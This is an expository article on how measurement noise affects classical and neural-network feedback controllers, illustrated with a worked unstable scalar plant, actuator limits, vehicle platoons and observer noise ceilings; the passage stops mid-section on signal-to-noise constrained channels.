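# Input noise tolerance and failure signalling in classical and learned controllers

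## Where noise enters a control loop and what tolerating it means

A feedback controller keeps a physical system near a desired condition by measuring it, comparing the measurement with the target and acting on the difference. Thermostats, autopilots and most robots work this way. Their measurements are never exact, so the controller acts partly on error. Control engineers have standard methods for calculating how much of this error a system can tolerate, and for raising an alarm when the error no longer matches what they planned for. Many newer controllers are neural networks trained on data, and the standard calculations mostly do not apply to them without modification.

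### The loop and its parts

A heated house has all the parts of a control loop. The house is the plant, the physical system under control. The thermometer is the sensor. The thermostat is the controller, the rule that turns measurements into commands, and the boiler is the actuator, which carries out the commands. Heat from the boiler changes the temperature, the thermometer measures the change, and the thermostat's next command depends on the new reading. Engineers call this a closed loop.

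Disturbances and measurement noise enter a control loop at different places. A lecture from Linköping University uses the example of a solar-heated house. Sunshine, wind, open windows and the number of people indoors change the temperature itself, and the lecture classes them as system disturbances. Rounding in the sensor and temperature differences between rooms affect only the reading, so they are measurement noise, which is the difference between what a sensor reports and the true value. Measurement noise can be constant as well as random. For example, a thermometer in direct sun can be wrong by the same two degrees all afternoon. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) draws the loop with x as the true value and y = x + n as the measured one, where n is the measurement noise, and only y goes back to the controller.

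Without feedback, a thermometer that reads one degree low only spoils the temperature record. If a thermostat uses that thermometer, it heats the house until the reading is right, which leaves the house one degree too warm. Åström lists only two bad properties of feedback: it can carry measurement errors into the system being controlled, and it can cause instability.

Raising a controller's gain does not reduce the effect of sensor noise. *Noise Performance* (2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, works through a very simple loop in which the controller multiplies the measured error by a fixed gain to produce the command. Raising the gain shrinks the effect of a disturbance that enters just ahead of the plant, which is a large part of why engineers want high gain. But the plant responds to sensor noise exactly as strongly as to a change in the target, because both reach the controller through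 the same subtraction. In the lecture's larger example, an arm lifted by a propeller, higher gain brought the arm to its target sooner but also made it shake more for the same sensor noise.

### A running example

The house is a forgiving plant. Turn off the boiler and it cools to the outdoor temperature and stays there. Noise matters more when the plant is unstable, and a plant with a single number for its state is enough to show why:

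x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k)

y(k) = x(k) + n(k), with n(k) never larger in size than N

u(k) = −0.7 y(k), with u(k) never larger in size than 1

k counts time steps, x is the plant's distance from where it should be, y is the measurement, n is the noise, and u is the command. The limit of 1 comes from the actuator.

If u stays at zero, every step multiplies x by 1.2, so x moves away from the target faster the farther it has gone. A broomstick balanced on a palm falls in the same way, because a small lean produces a small sideways pull, which makes it lean more. The plant would stay put only if x were exactly zero. An offset of 0.01 doubles about every four steps and passes 1 after 26 steps.

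Now switch the controller on. Putting its rule into the first equation gives

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) − 0.7 n(k),

which holds as long as the command stays within the actuator's limit. With exact measurements the offset halves at every step, so the controller has turned a runaway plant into one that settles. The second term is the price. Suppose the plant sits at exactly zero and the sensor reports 0.1. The controller commands −0.07 and the plant moves to −0.07, although there was nothing to correct. If the following readings are exact, the offset shrinks to −0.035, then −0.0175, and dies out. Noise that arrives at every step leaves no time for that, and how large x then becomes depends on the loop's noise gain, the largest ratio of a resulting signal's size to the size of the noise that caused it.

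Every real control loop has an actuator limit. For the motor that positions the head of a hard disk, Åström gives a maximum current of 0.5 amperes, which limits acceleration to 500 metres per second squared, and a maximum voltage of 5 volts, which limits speed to 2.5 metres per second. Such limits mostly slow the response of a stable plant, but in the running example they can make recovery impossible. Far enough from zero, the 20 per cent drift per step exceeds the largest possible command, and no controller can then bring x back.

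### Three ways to describe noise

Nobody knows the noise in advance, so any calculation has to start from an assumption about what it could be. Engineers usually assume a limit on its size at every instant, a limit on its total energy, or a probability distribution. This assumption determines what kind of guarantee the calculation can produce.

The running example uses a hard limit: n(k) never exceeds N. This allows a guarantee without exceptions, such as "x never exceeds this value". In *Feedback Control Theory*, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) tabulate what each kind of input limit implies for the output of a stable linear system, one whose response is proportional to its input. A limit on the input's peak limits the output's peak but not its energy, since the noise may go on forever.

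To guarantee performance under any noise between −N and N, the engineer has to plan for noise that takes its largest value at every step, always with the most harmful sign. Few sensors behave like that. If the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, its mean square is N²/3, but a worst-case calculation has to use N². *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) compares the two approaches for controllers designed from recorded data. In its case study, the method that assumed only a hard bound failed to produce a safety controller for a physical system, while the method that used the noise distribution succeeded.

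An energy limit caps the sum of the squared noise values over the whole run, so it allows large errors if they are brief. For the same class of systems, the table by Doyle and colleagues shows that limited input energy bounds both the energy and the peak of the output, which is again a worst-case guarantee. *H-infinity control*, a standard design method, uses this description of noise. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023) explains that the designer optimises worst-case performance over all disturbances of energy at most 1. An energy limit is a weak fit for ordinary sensor noise, which does not stop. A constant error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum at each step, so it reaches a limit of 1 after a hundred steps, and the guarantee does not apply beyond that point.

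A designer who models noise with a probability distribution can ask for good average performance or a high probability of success. The most common choice, the normal distribution, has no largest value, so the designer cannot guarantee that failure will never occur. Noise exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 readings, or every seven or eight seconds for a sensor read 50 times a second, and larger errors occur less often. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes the same division in robot planning, where planners maximise the probability that the robot completes its task as specified when disturbances are random, and can guarantee completion in the worst case when disturbances are bounded.

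Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) compared a probability model of noise, a limit on its energy and a limit on its size at each instant, for the problem of estimating a plant's state from noisy measurements. Under the probability model, a probability density over possible states contains all the information in the measurements. Under either limit, that information is contained in the set of states that could have produced the readings without breaking the limit. For an energy limit, the set is an ellipsoid, and the equations for its centre are those of the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random noise. Bertsekas and Rhodes considered the limit at each instant more important in practice, but its set has no simple shape, so they used an ellipsoid that encloses it. The assumption that fits real sensors least well gives the most convenient mathematics, which partly explains why all three descriptions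 are still in use.

### Tolerance, gain and alarms

A control loop's noise tolerance is the largest noise at which it still meets a stated requirement, so the same loop has different tolerances for different requirements. In the running example, the requirement that x stay within 0.5 fails at a smaller N than the requirement that the plant never run away.

How much noise an experiment can tolerate depends on what it must establish. In *Exact Noise Limits for Bounded Scalar Stabilization Experiments*, Peregudin and Dinh (2026) study how much noise an experiment can withstand and still establish that an unknown plant can be stabilised. The plant has one state and bounded inputs. Its measurements are exact, but noise disturbs the plant itself, within an energy budget that grows with the length of the experiment. After the experiment, many plant models still fit the data. The experiment can generally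 tolerate more noise if each model only has to be stabilisable, possibly by a different gain, than if one gain must stabilise them all. For unstable plants, a short experiment can succeed at noise levels where every sufficiently long one fails.

How much noise a loop passes on is separate from how much it can withstand. A loop can be far from instability and still destroy its actuator by responding to every small fluctuation in the sensor signal. Noise gain measures how much noise the loop passes on, and an engineer may need one figure for the plant's motion and another for the commands.

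Both calculations assume that the description of the noise is correct, and the loop's own behaviour may not reveal when it is wrong. Many controllers use integral action, which keeps adjusting the command for as long as any measured error remains. Åström proves that if such a loop settles, the measured error must be zero. If the thermometer has drifted by five degrees, the display will then show the set temperature while the house is five degrees off. Detecting the drift requires another source of information, such as a model that predicts the sensor's readings. The ellipsoid of Bertsekas and Rhodes includes such a model. Its equations add up the weighted squared mismatches between readings and predictions, and if the energy limit holds, the total cannot exceed 1. A total above 1 means that no possible state is consistent with the readings, so some assumption is false. A total below 1 is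 less conclusive, because a small fault may not raise it above 1.

### Learned controllers

The controller in the running example consists of the number 0.7, which an engineer can choose with pencil and paper. A learned controller, usually called a policy, is a neural network. A program trains it by adjusting the numbers inside the network until its commands score well in simulation or match recorded examples.

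*A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes a small policy for flying a four-propeller drone. The policy has 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs, or roughly 5,600 adjustable numbers. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used a single network with 2,084 adjustable numbers to fly ten different drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The network replaces the 0.7 in the familiar control loop. It receives position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and its own previous command, and outputs four motor commands.

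At the other extreme, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most VLAs for handling objects output a chunk of future actions at once, because models that compute only a few times a second have to control robots that need commands tens of times a second. An error in one image can therefore affect a whole chunk of commands. N is also harder to define for a VLA. In the running example, N is one number in the same units as x, but a camera image has many thousands of pixel values that can be wrong in combination.

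The main obstacle, more than size, is that the ratio of command change to measurement error in a network differs from one input to the next, and training constrains it only indirectly, at the training inputs. In the running example, that ratio is 0.7 wherever the plant is. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes the same difficulty for stability, which has to hold over the entire domain even though networks learn from a finite set of samples. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) and *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) also start from the observation that learned controllers do not come with guarantees. All three obtain guarantees by adding formal verification, so a bound is possible, but it takes work beyond ordinary training.

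The drone policy of Eschmann and colleagues shows what ordinary training rewards. They first trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained one small network to imitate them all. The reward for the 1,000 policies penalised distance from the target, heading error, abrupt changes of command and leaving the permitted region. The penalty on abrupt changes probably discourages some overreaction to noise, but it sets no limit on it. In real flights, the small network relied too heavily on its velocity readings, which in practice arrive late or drift. On some drones, the late readings coincided with vertical oscillations, which a correction based on the accelerometer substantially reduced. For future versions, the team suggests, among other changes, adding more noise to the velocity readings during training. That should help, but it adds more samples, and the objection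 about finite samples still applies.

The evidence for VLAs is rougher. Kadam and Parsa review findings that some models fail after small changes to the scene, which their near-perfect benchmark scores did not predict. These changes are not strictly measurement noise, since the camera records them correctly, but they are still small input changes that have a large effect on the output.

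## How noise travels through a loop and into later stages

Feedback carries the effect of a single sensor error around the loop repeatedly. For linear systems, engineers can add up the effects of all these passes with a little algebra.

### From sensor error to plant and command

If the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different height and a shift in time. One complex number records both changes, and the system's frequency response gives this number for every frequency. Below, P is the plant's frequency response and C is the controller's. An unstable plant never settles on its own, but the algebra still holds if the closed loop is stable.

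With the target at zero and no disturbances, the loop is

x = P u

u = −C (x + n)

Putting the second line into the first and collecting the terms in x gives the plant's response to measurement noise:

x = −PC/(1 + PC) · n

Putting the first line into the second gives the command's response:

u = −C/(1 + PC) · n

Suppose the sensor is perfect but something adds a disturbance d to the plant's output. The same steps give x = d/(1 + PC). Engineers call 1/(1 + PC) the sensitivity function, S, which is the share of the disturbance that remains after feedback. They call PC/(1 + PC) the complementary sensitivity function, T, which is the share of the sensor noise that reaches the plant's output. The two fractions have the same denominator and their numerators add up to it, so S + T = 1 at every frequency, whatever the controller.

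Each trip round the loop multiplies a signal by the loop gain, PC. If the loop gain is 9 at some frequency, S is 0.1 and T is 0.9, so feedback removes nine tenths of a disturbance but passes on nine tenths of the noise. If it is 1/9, S and T swap values. No controller can make S and T both small at the same frequency.

Designers can use different loop gains for disturbances and sensor noise because the two mostly occupy different frequencies. In *Performance of Feedback Systems*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese describe the usual approach, which is a large loop gain at low frequencies, where most disturbances lie, and a small one at high frequencies, where most sensor noise lies.

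The range in between is difficult because S and T are complex numbers, so their sizes can add up to more than 1. If delays in the loop invert the signal so that the loop gain is −0.5, then S is 2 and T is −1, and feedback doubles the disturbance while passing on all the noise. Some amplification is usually unavoidable because pushing S down at one frequency makes it rise at another, which Åström calls the water-bed effect. An unstable plant makes the overall amplification worse.

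In the running example, if the sensor error n is constant, x stops changing when x = 0.5x − 0.7n. This gives x = −1.4n, so the loop amplifies the error. If the error flips sign at every step, x settles into flipping too, at 0.47 times the error's size. T is therefore 1.4 and S is −0.4 for constant signals, while T is −0.47 and S is 1.47 for alternating ones, and the two add up to 1 in both cases.

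A loop can have small noise responses and still fail. In *The closed-loop system*, Johansson pairs an unstable plant with a controller that cancels the instability exactly on paper. Neither noise response exceeds 1 in magnitude, but a disturbance entering ahead of the plant makes the output grow without limit. Johansson advises checking every response in the loop.

### Noise in the commands

Most plants barely respond to fast signals because they have mass or heat capacity. At high frequencies P is therefore close to zero, 1 + PC is close to 1, and the command's response to noise, C/(1 + PC), is close to C. The plant smooths the noise out, but the actuator receives it multiplied by the full controller gain, so doubling the gain doubles the actuator's jitter.

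The textbook chapter *Controller Design* warns that the rapid variations noise causes in the command wear out valves and motors and can push an actuator to its limit. It defines the noise gain as the largest magnitude of C/(1 + PC) over all frequencies, where P is the process and C is the controller. Multiplying this gain by the standard deviation of the noise gives a crude estimate of how much the command will fluctuate. For a controller with proportional and integral action, the noise gain is roughly the proportional gain times the largest magnitude of S = 1/(1 + PC). In one of the chapter's examples, a proportional gain of 0.5 and a largest S of 1.56 give a noise gain of about 0.78.

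Derivative action, which responds to how fast the measurement is changing, makes the problem much worse because noise changes fast. Without a filter, its noise gain has no upper limit. With a suitable filter, it is about the derivative gain divided by the filter's time constant, so a derivative gain of 1 and a time constant of 0.2 give a noise gain of 5. According to Garpinger (2009), in *Design of Robust PID Controllers with Constrained Control Signal Activity*, sensitivity to noise is the main reason derivative action is often disabled in industry.

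Published noise gains are not always comparable. *Measurement noise filtering for PID controllers* (Romero Segovia, Hägglund and Åström, 2014) measures noise gain from the filtered measurement to the command, so its gains exclude the noise that the filter has already removed.

Filtering can reduce valve movement with little loss of control performance. *Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering* (2022) simulated four standard industrial plants and measured the total distance the control valve moved. On a plant made of four equal lags, a filter that reduced control performance by about 2 per cent cut valve travel by 70 to 80 per cent. On a plant with a time delay, however, the lightest filters increased travel, while heavier ones reduced it. The simulated valve was ideal, so these results don't show how much longer a real valve would last.

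### Reducing the response to one number

A frequency response has a value for every frequency, and a designer usually wants a single figure. Which figure is right depends on how the designer has described the noise. In the running example, each x is a weighted sum of past errors:

x(k) = −0.7 [n(k−1) + 0.5 n(k−2) + 0.25 n(k−3) + …]

The weights 0.7, 0.35, 0.175 and so on are the sizes of the loop's pulse response, which is how much one error of size 1 changes x at each later step.

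Suppose first that the noise never exceeds N in size. The sum is largest when every past error has size N and the same sign. Since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, x can approach 0.7 × 2 × N = 1.4N. A constant error of N takes x from rest to 0.7N, then 1.05N, then 1.225N, and so on towards 1.4N without reaching it. For any linear loop sampled in steps, the peak-to-peak gain is the sum of the absolute values of the pulse response. *External Input-Output Stability*, another lecture by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, shows that no smaller gain gives a bound that holds for all noise within the limit. For continuous time, the proof constructs the worst noise by giving each past error the sign that makes its contribution positive.

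Now suppose the noise is white, meaning that each error is independent of the others, with standard deviation s. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance of x is

0.49 s² (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …) = 0.653 s²

and its standard deviation is about 0.81s. Engineers call this ratio, 0.81, the H2 norm. It can also be found from the frequency response, by averaging the squared gain over all frequencies and taking the square root. If the noise is stronger at some frequencies than others, the average has to be weighted accordingly, but *Controller Design* points out that engineers rarely know the noise in that much detail.

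The worst case adds the weights, while the white-noise calculation adds their squares, because independent errors partly cancel. The first result is a limit and the second is a typical size. For noise equally likely to fall anywhere between −N and N, s is 0.58N and the standard deviation of x is 0.47N, exactly a third of the worst case. The worst case of 1.4N is still realistic, because in this loop it results from a constant error, like that of the thermometer in the sun.

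The worst-case energy gain, or H-infinity norm, is the largest value of the frequency response. It applies to noise with limited energy. The MathWorks documentation also describes it as a root-mean-square gain, and in that form it applies to ordinary sensor noise. For x it is 1.4, the same as the peak-to-peak gain, because a constant error is the worst input by both measures.

The three figures differ for the command. White noise gives it a standard deviation of 0.90s. Its energy gain is 1.03, reached when the error changes sign at every step. Its peak is 1.68N, reached when a long constant error moves x close to −1.4N and the error then changes sign, so that the offset and the new error push the command in the same direction. These figures assume that the command stays within the actuator's limit of 1.

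They also assume that the system is linear. Dahleh and Verghese's lecture on stability gives the counterexample of a system in which x changes at the rate −x + eˣu. Without input, x settles to zero. If x starts at zero and u is held at 0.3, x settles near 0.49, but if u is held at 1, x grows without limit. No single gain describes such a system, and a loop with a neural network in it can have the same problem.

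### Changing the controller gain

If the controller gain is g instead of 0.7, the running example becomes x(k+1) = (1.2 − g) x(k) − g n(k). The last column also includes a disturbance that pushes the plant by at most D at every step, to show both sides of the trade-off.

| Controller gain | Worst-case x, noise up to N | Deviation of x, white noise | Deviation of command, white noise | Worst-case x, disturbance up to D |
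|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0N | 0.69s | 0.36s | 10D |
| 0.7 | 1.4N | 0.81s | 0.90s | 2D |
| 1.0 | 1.25N | 1.02s | 1.43s | 1.25D |

Going from 0.3 to 1.0 cuts the effect of the disturbance by a factor of eight, but white noise then moves the plant about 1.5 times as much and the actuator four times as much.

The worst-case noise column shows the opposite trend because the plant is unstable. At a gain of 0.3, the controller only just overcomes the drift, so a constant sensor error pushes x far before the command and the drift balance. On a stable plant of the same form, lowering the gain would reduce the effect of a constant error.

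Instability also limits how far the noise response can be reduced. The deviation of x under white noise reaches its minimum of 0.66s at a controller gain of about 0.37 and rises again at lower gains. Dahleh and colleagues explain in their lecture on performance that no controller can attenuate noise at every frequency if the plant is unstable. In this example, the energy gain from noise to x is above 1 for every controller gain that stabilises the plant.

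### Stages in series

The output of one loop is often the input of another. In process plants, one controller commonly sets the target for a second, faster one. *Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering* points out that noise then enters the second loop through its target, so filtering that loop's sensor does not remove it. The filter has to act on the difference between target and measurement.

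When stages are connected in series, the overall energy gain is at most the product of the stages' energy gains, and the same is true of peak-to-peak gains. This bound can be exact. For example, if the x of one copy of the running example is the sensor error of a second copy, the two together turn a constant error of N into 1.4 × 1.4 × N = 1.96N.

The bound can also be far too high. Suppose the second stage outputs the change in x from one step to the next. Its peak-to-peak gain is 2, so the bound for the pair is 2.8, but the true figure is 1.4 because the loop amplifies constant errors most and the second stage removes them. An engineer who multiplies the gains along a long chain of such stages can reject a good design.

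This rule does not hold for standard deviations. For the two copies in series, multiplying 0.81 by itself gives a deviation of 0.65s, but the correct value is 0.84s because the noise leaving the first copy is no longer white. It has lost much of its fast variation, and the second copy amplifies slow variation most. Multiplying the first stage's deviation by the second stage's energy gain gives an upper bound, here 1.13s.

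### A line of vehicles

A line of cars or lorries, each following the one ahead, is a long series of nearly identical stages, so a disturbance can grow large even if the gain at each stage is only slightly above 1. Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, describe string stability as the requirement that disturbances do not grow from one vehicle to the next. They add that, for long lines, the bound must not depend on the number of vehicles. *Integrated Longitudinal and Lateral Control for High-Speed Platooning of Articulated Vehicles* (2026) uses a version in which the ratio of each vehicle's error to that of the vehicle ahead must have a magnitude of at most 1. *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* (2026) says the energy-based criterion is popular because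 engineers can check it from the frequency response.

As an example, let every car choose its acceleration by the rule

acceleration = 0.2 (gap − h v) + 0.4 (speed of the car ahead − v)

in metres and seconds, where v is the car's own speed, the gap excludes a fixed standstill distance, and h is the time gap the driver has selected. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) gives a general condition for string stability, which for these numbers becomes 0.4h + 0.1h² ≥ 1. A time gap of one second gives 0.5 and fails. Two seconds gives 1.2 and passes.

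Suppose the leader's speed swings by 1 km/h either way every 21.5 seconds, the period that the one-second setting amplifies most. Each follower multiplies the swing by 1.106, so the tenth follower swings by 2.7 km/h and the twentieth by 7.5 km/h. At the two-second setting, each follower multiplies the same swing by 0.89, leaving 0.31 km/h at the tenth follower and 0.10 km/h at the twentieth. A single car following a steady leader settles at either setting, so a test with one car could easily miss the amplification.

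A follower has to match a lasting change in the leader's speed, or the gap between them would keep growing or shrinking, so not every disturbance can be required to shrink. Similarly, *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) requires only that accelerations do not grow, because with its spacing rule the acceleration gain for constant signals is exactly 1.

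Road tests support the example's point about the time gap. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review of experiments on adaptive cruise control, reports that short time-gap settings led to unstable behaviour while longer ones promoted string stability. *A unified dynamical modeling framework* finds that gains fitted to commercially available systems do not meet its condition. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) warns that string-unstable cruise control can produce traffic jams with no apparent cause, as human drivers already do.

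Better control can shorten the safe time gap between vehicles. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulated a cooperative cruise controller on an aggressive standard drive cycle and found that errors grew from one vehicle to the next at a gap of 0.2 seconds, but not at gaps above about 0.4 seconds.

So far only the leader has introduced an error, but in practice every car has noisy sensors. If each car adds an error of up to 1 unit and passes on 0.9 of what it receives, the total never exceeds 10 units, however long the line. If each car passes on the full error, the twentieth car can be off by 20 units, and if each passes on 1.1 times what it receives, by 57. To keep the total bounded as the line grows, each car must pass on less error than it receives.

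This accumulation appears in the analysis by Trakas and colleagues. They prove that each car stays within the speed range of the car ahead, plus a fixed offset, and the offsets add up along the line. With an offset of 0.1 km/h, this bound alone would allow the hundredth car an extra 10 km/h. They need a separate argument to show that speeds and spacing errors stay bounded regardless of the line's length. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes disturbances at every vehicle in its definition of string stability and uses neural network certificates to prove the bound.

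The choice between energy and peak also matters for a line of vehicles, because a driver worried about the car in front cares about the peak. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) simulated five vehicles with noise on all their measurements. The line was string stable in energy but not necessarily in peak value, which may explain small overshoots in the results, although the noise could also have caused them.

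Trakas and colleagues point out that a string-stable line of vehicles, which smooths out small speed changes, can still crash in hard braking because the controller can command more force than the brakes can deliver.

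## How much noise a loop can absorb before it fails

Bounded additive noise cannot destabilise a stable linear loop. The running example, x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) − 0.7 n(k), settles because of the factor 0.5, which noise does not change. A starting offset dies out regardless of the noise, and the part of x caused by noise grows only in proportion to the noise. So x stays bounded, although it can still become too large for its purpose.

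The noise such a loop can tolerate is the largest acceptable value of a signal divided by that signal's noise gain. The worst-case gain from noise to x is 1.4, so x stays within 0.5 if N is at most 0.5/1.4, or 0.36. For normally distributed white noise, an engineer can instead require three standard deviations of x to fit within 0.5. With a gain of 0.81, the noise can then have a standard deviation of up to 0.5/(3 × 0.81), or 0.21.

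Disturbances reduce how much noise the loop can tolerate. A disturbance of up to D at every step moves x by up to 2D, so the condition becomes 1.4N + 2D ≤ 0.5. If D is 0.1, the noise tolerance falls from 0.36 to 0.21.

A loop fails outright only if something invalidates the linear calculation, such as an actuator limit, another nonlinearity, or an error that grows with the signal.

### When the actuator reaches its limit

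In the running example, noise can produce a command of at most 1.68N, and the actuator can deliver at most 1. The actuator therefore cannot saturate until N reaches 1/1.68, or about 0.6. Below that level, the linear figures hold exactly.

The loop can saturate without failing. At a positive x, the plant's drift adds 0.2x per step and the strongest opposing command subtracts 1, so the two balance at x = 5. The plant can at best stay at that point, and beyond it x keeps growing even with a perfect sensor and the actuator at full power.

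The noise most able to bring x from rest to 5 is a constant error of −N, because a higher x or a more negative error at one step never gives a lower x at the next, whether or not the actuator is saturated. Under this error, x climbs until the drift equals the controller's correction, 0.2x = 0.7(x − N), which gives x = 1.4N, as in the linear loop. Holding the plant there takes a command of −0.28N, which the actuator can deliver only if N is at most 1/0.28, or about 3.57. At that value, x balances at exactly 5. With any larger N, there is no balance point below 5, and x goes past 5.

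With N = 4, for example, the constant error moves x from 0 to 1, 2.2, 3.64, 4.62 and 5.11, after which even a perfect sensor would not help. Noise that averages to zero can have the same effect. An error of size 4 that flips sign at every step would move x by only 1.9 in a purely linear loop, but with the actuator limit it takes x past 5 in 15 steps. While the actuator is saturated, a small change in x does not change the command, so the loop does not correct the drift.

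The same derivations give the tolerance for other controller gains:

| Controller gain | Largest N that keeps x within 0.5 | Largest N without saturation | Largest N without escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 3.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 4.00 |

A higher gain makes the actuator saturate sooner but makes escape harder, so the onset of saturation is a poor guide to how close a loop is to failure. The escape figures assume that nothing else pushes the plant. A steady push of 0.1 lowers the point of no return from 5 to 4.5, and the tolerance at a gain of 0.7 from 3.57 to 3.07.

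Stein (2003), a control engineer who worked on the X-29, an unstable research aircraft with forward-swept wings, notes that any unstable plant with a limited actuator is only locally stable. He simulated a prototype X-29 controller with a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. The aircraft responded normally to small step commands. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their limit, and slightly larger ones made the aircraft diverge. A command triggered the divergence here, rather than sensor noise, but both use up the same actuator range. In 1989, a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, also designed to be unstable, crashed on landing. Stein reports that the media blamed control laws that became unstable when the surfaces reached their rate limits, though the official findings were still pending when he gave his lecture.

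### Nonlinear loops

For nonlinear loops that no single gain describes, input-to-state stability uses a curve instead. A loop has this property if, for every starting point and every bounded noise,

size of x at time t ≤ β(size of x at the start, t) + γ(largest noise so far).

The function β covers the starting offset and fades to zero with time, while γ is zero without noise and increases with the noise. For the running example without its actuator limit, β is 0.5ᵏ times the starting offset and γ is 1.4N. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, presents the property as the nonlinear counterpart of finite gain in linear systems. Input-to-state stability combines two older requirements: the plant must settle when left alone, and it must have what *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) calls robustness to external disturbances.

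The first demand implies the second in a linear system, but not in a nonlinear one. Dashkovskiy (2025) notes in *Introduction to input-to-state stability* that even if a nonlinear system settles without input, a bounded input may produce an unbounded state, and an input that fades to zero may leave the state away from zero. The earlier example, in which x changes at the rate −x + eˣu, is one such system. A constant u can hold x steady only if u = x e⁻ˣ, which never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. Starting from zero, the system therefore tolerates a constant input only up to 1/e. The running example with its actuator limit also has a bound only if the noise and starting offset are small enough.

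Input-to-state stability guarantees that a curve γ exists, but the curve may be far too steep to be useful. High-gain observers are an example. An observer estimates quantities that a sensor does not measure, such as speed from a series of positions. A high-gain observer does this quickly by reacting strongly to each new reading. *A High-Gain Nonlinear Observer with Limited Gain Power* (2015) reports that the standard design is input-to-state stable with respect to sensor noise, but that its noise gain grows as the observer gain to the power p − 1, where p is the number of state variables. With three variables, an observer that is ten times faster can be a hundred times noisier.

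Esfandiari and Shakarami (2019), in *Output Feedback Controllers Based on a Bank of High-Gain Observers*, go further and derive an explicit noise ceiling. Their controller runs several observers side by side and uses a weighted average of the estimates. A setting ε between 0 and 1 fixes the observers' speed, with small values giving fast ones. The guarantee holds for noise up to

N* = (h εᵖ⁻¹ − 4 b εᵖ) / (2 (a₁ ε + a₂)).

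Here h reflects how much estimation error the controller can absorb, b comes from a bound on the plant dynamics that the observers do not model, and a₁ and a₂ depend on the observer design. If all four are set to 1 for illustration, the noise ceiling for a plant with two variables is 0.019 at ε = 0.05, peaks at 0.028 near ε = 0.12 and falls to zero at ε = 0.25. Fast observers amplify the noise, while slow ones let the unmodelled dynamics build up an error that the noise adds to. With three variables, the peak drops to 0.004.

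The proof also requires the estimates to become accurate before the plant leaves the region where the controller works. The ceiling N* is only a sufficient condition. Its constants come from chains of worst-case inequalities, so a loop may well survive noise above it, and the formula does not predict where the loop fails.

### Errors that grow with the signal

A sensor with a percentage error becomes less accurate as the plant moves away from its target. This kind of error can destabilise even a linear loop. Suppose the reading in the running example is off by up to N plus a fraction δ of x. Since the noise gain is 1.4, the largest x satisfies

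largest x ≤ 1.4 (N + δ × largest x), so largest x ≤ 1.4N / (1 − 1.4δ).

The proportional error feeds back on itself, so the total stays finite only if 1.4δ is below 1. The noise gain rises from 1.4 at δ = 0 to 4.7 at δ = 0.5, and the bound disappears at about δ = 0.71.

By the small-gain theorem, two stable systems that feed each other form a stable loop if the product of their gains is less than 1, because a signal shrinks each time it goes round. For nonlinear systems, the gains are curves. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) proved the corresponding result in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, which requires that applying one curve after the other always gives a smaller number than the one put in. Engineers also use the theorem when one of the systems is a neural network, because they need to know only the gains of the two systems.

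However, the theorem is often pessimistic because it ignores the sign of the error. In the example, its limit is exact for a sensor that reads too low. If the sensor shows only 29 per cent of the true x, the correction is 0.2x, which just cancels the drift. But a sensor that reads too high destabilises the loop only when it shows more than 3.14 times the true value, and the theorem stops guaranteeing stability well below that.

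Random proportional errors set a limit that no controller can remove. Ding, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *When Multiplicative Noise Stymies Control*, studied a plant that multiplies x by a at every step and a sensor that reports x times a random factor with mean 1 and variance σ². Irregular sampling can cause such errors, because a reading taken slightly late from an exponentially diverging plant is too large by a percentage. A linear controller can keep the mean square of x bounded only if a² ≤ 1 + 1/σ². This allows errors with a standard deviation of up to 151 per cent of the true value when a = 1.2, but only 35 per cent when a = 3.

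Using past readings does not help a linear controller. Ding and colleagues found that a nonlinear controller can do better, but in their worked case, with σ = 1, it raised the largest tolerable a by only 0.0016 from 1.4142. Their main theorem is that every controller fails when a is large enough, meaning that the probability of x staying within any fixed bound goes to zero. The theorem does not give this threshold. Proportional error is as harmful when x is 10 as when it is 0.1, whereas an additive error of 0.1 hardly matters once x has reached 10.

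### The minimum signal-to-noise ratio

Additive noise also sets a hard limit if the feedback signal has limited power. In *Feedback Stabilization Over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels*, Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2007) consider a loop with a communication link that adds white noise to the transmitted signal. The mean square of that signal must stay below a given power. They ask how large the ratio of signal power to noise variance must be for a linear controller to stabilise the plant.

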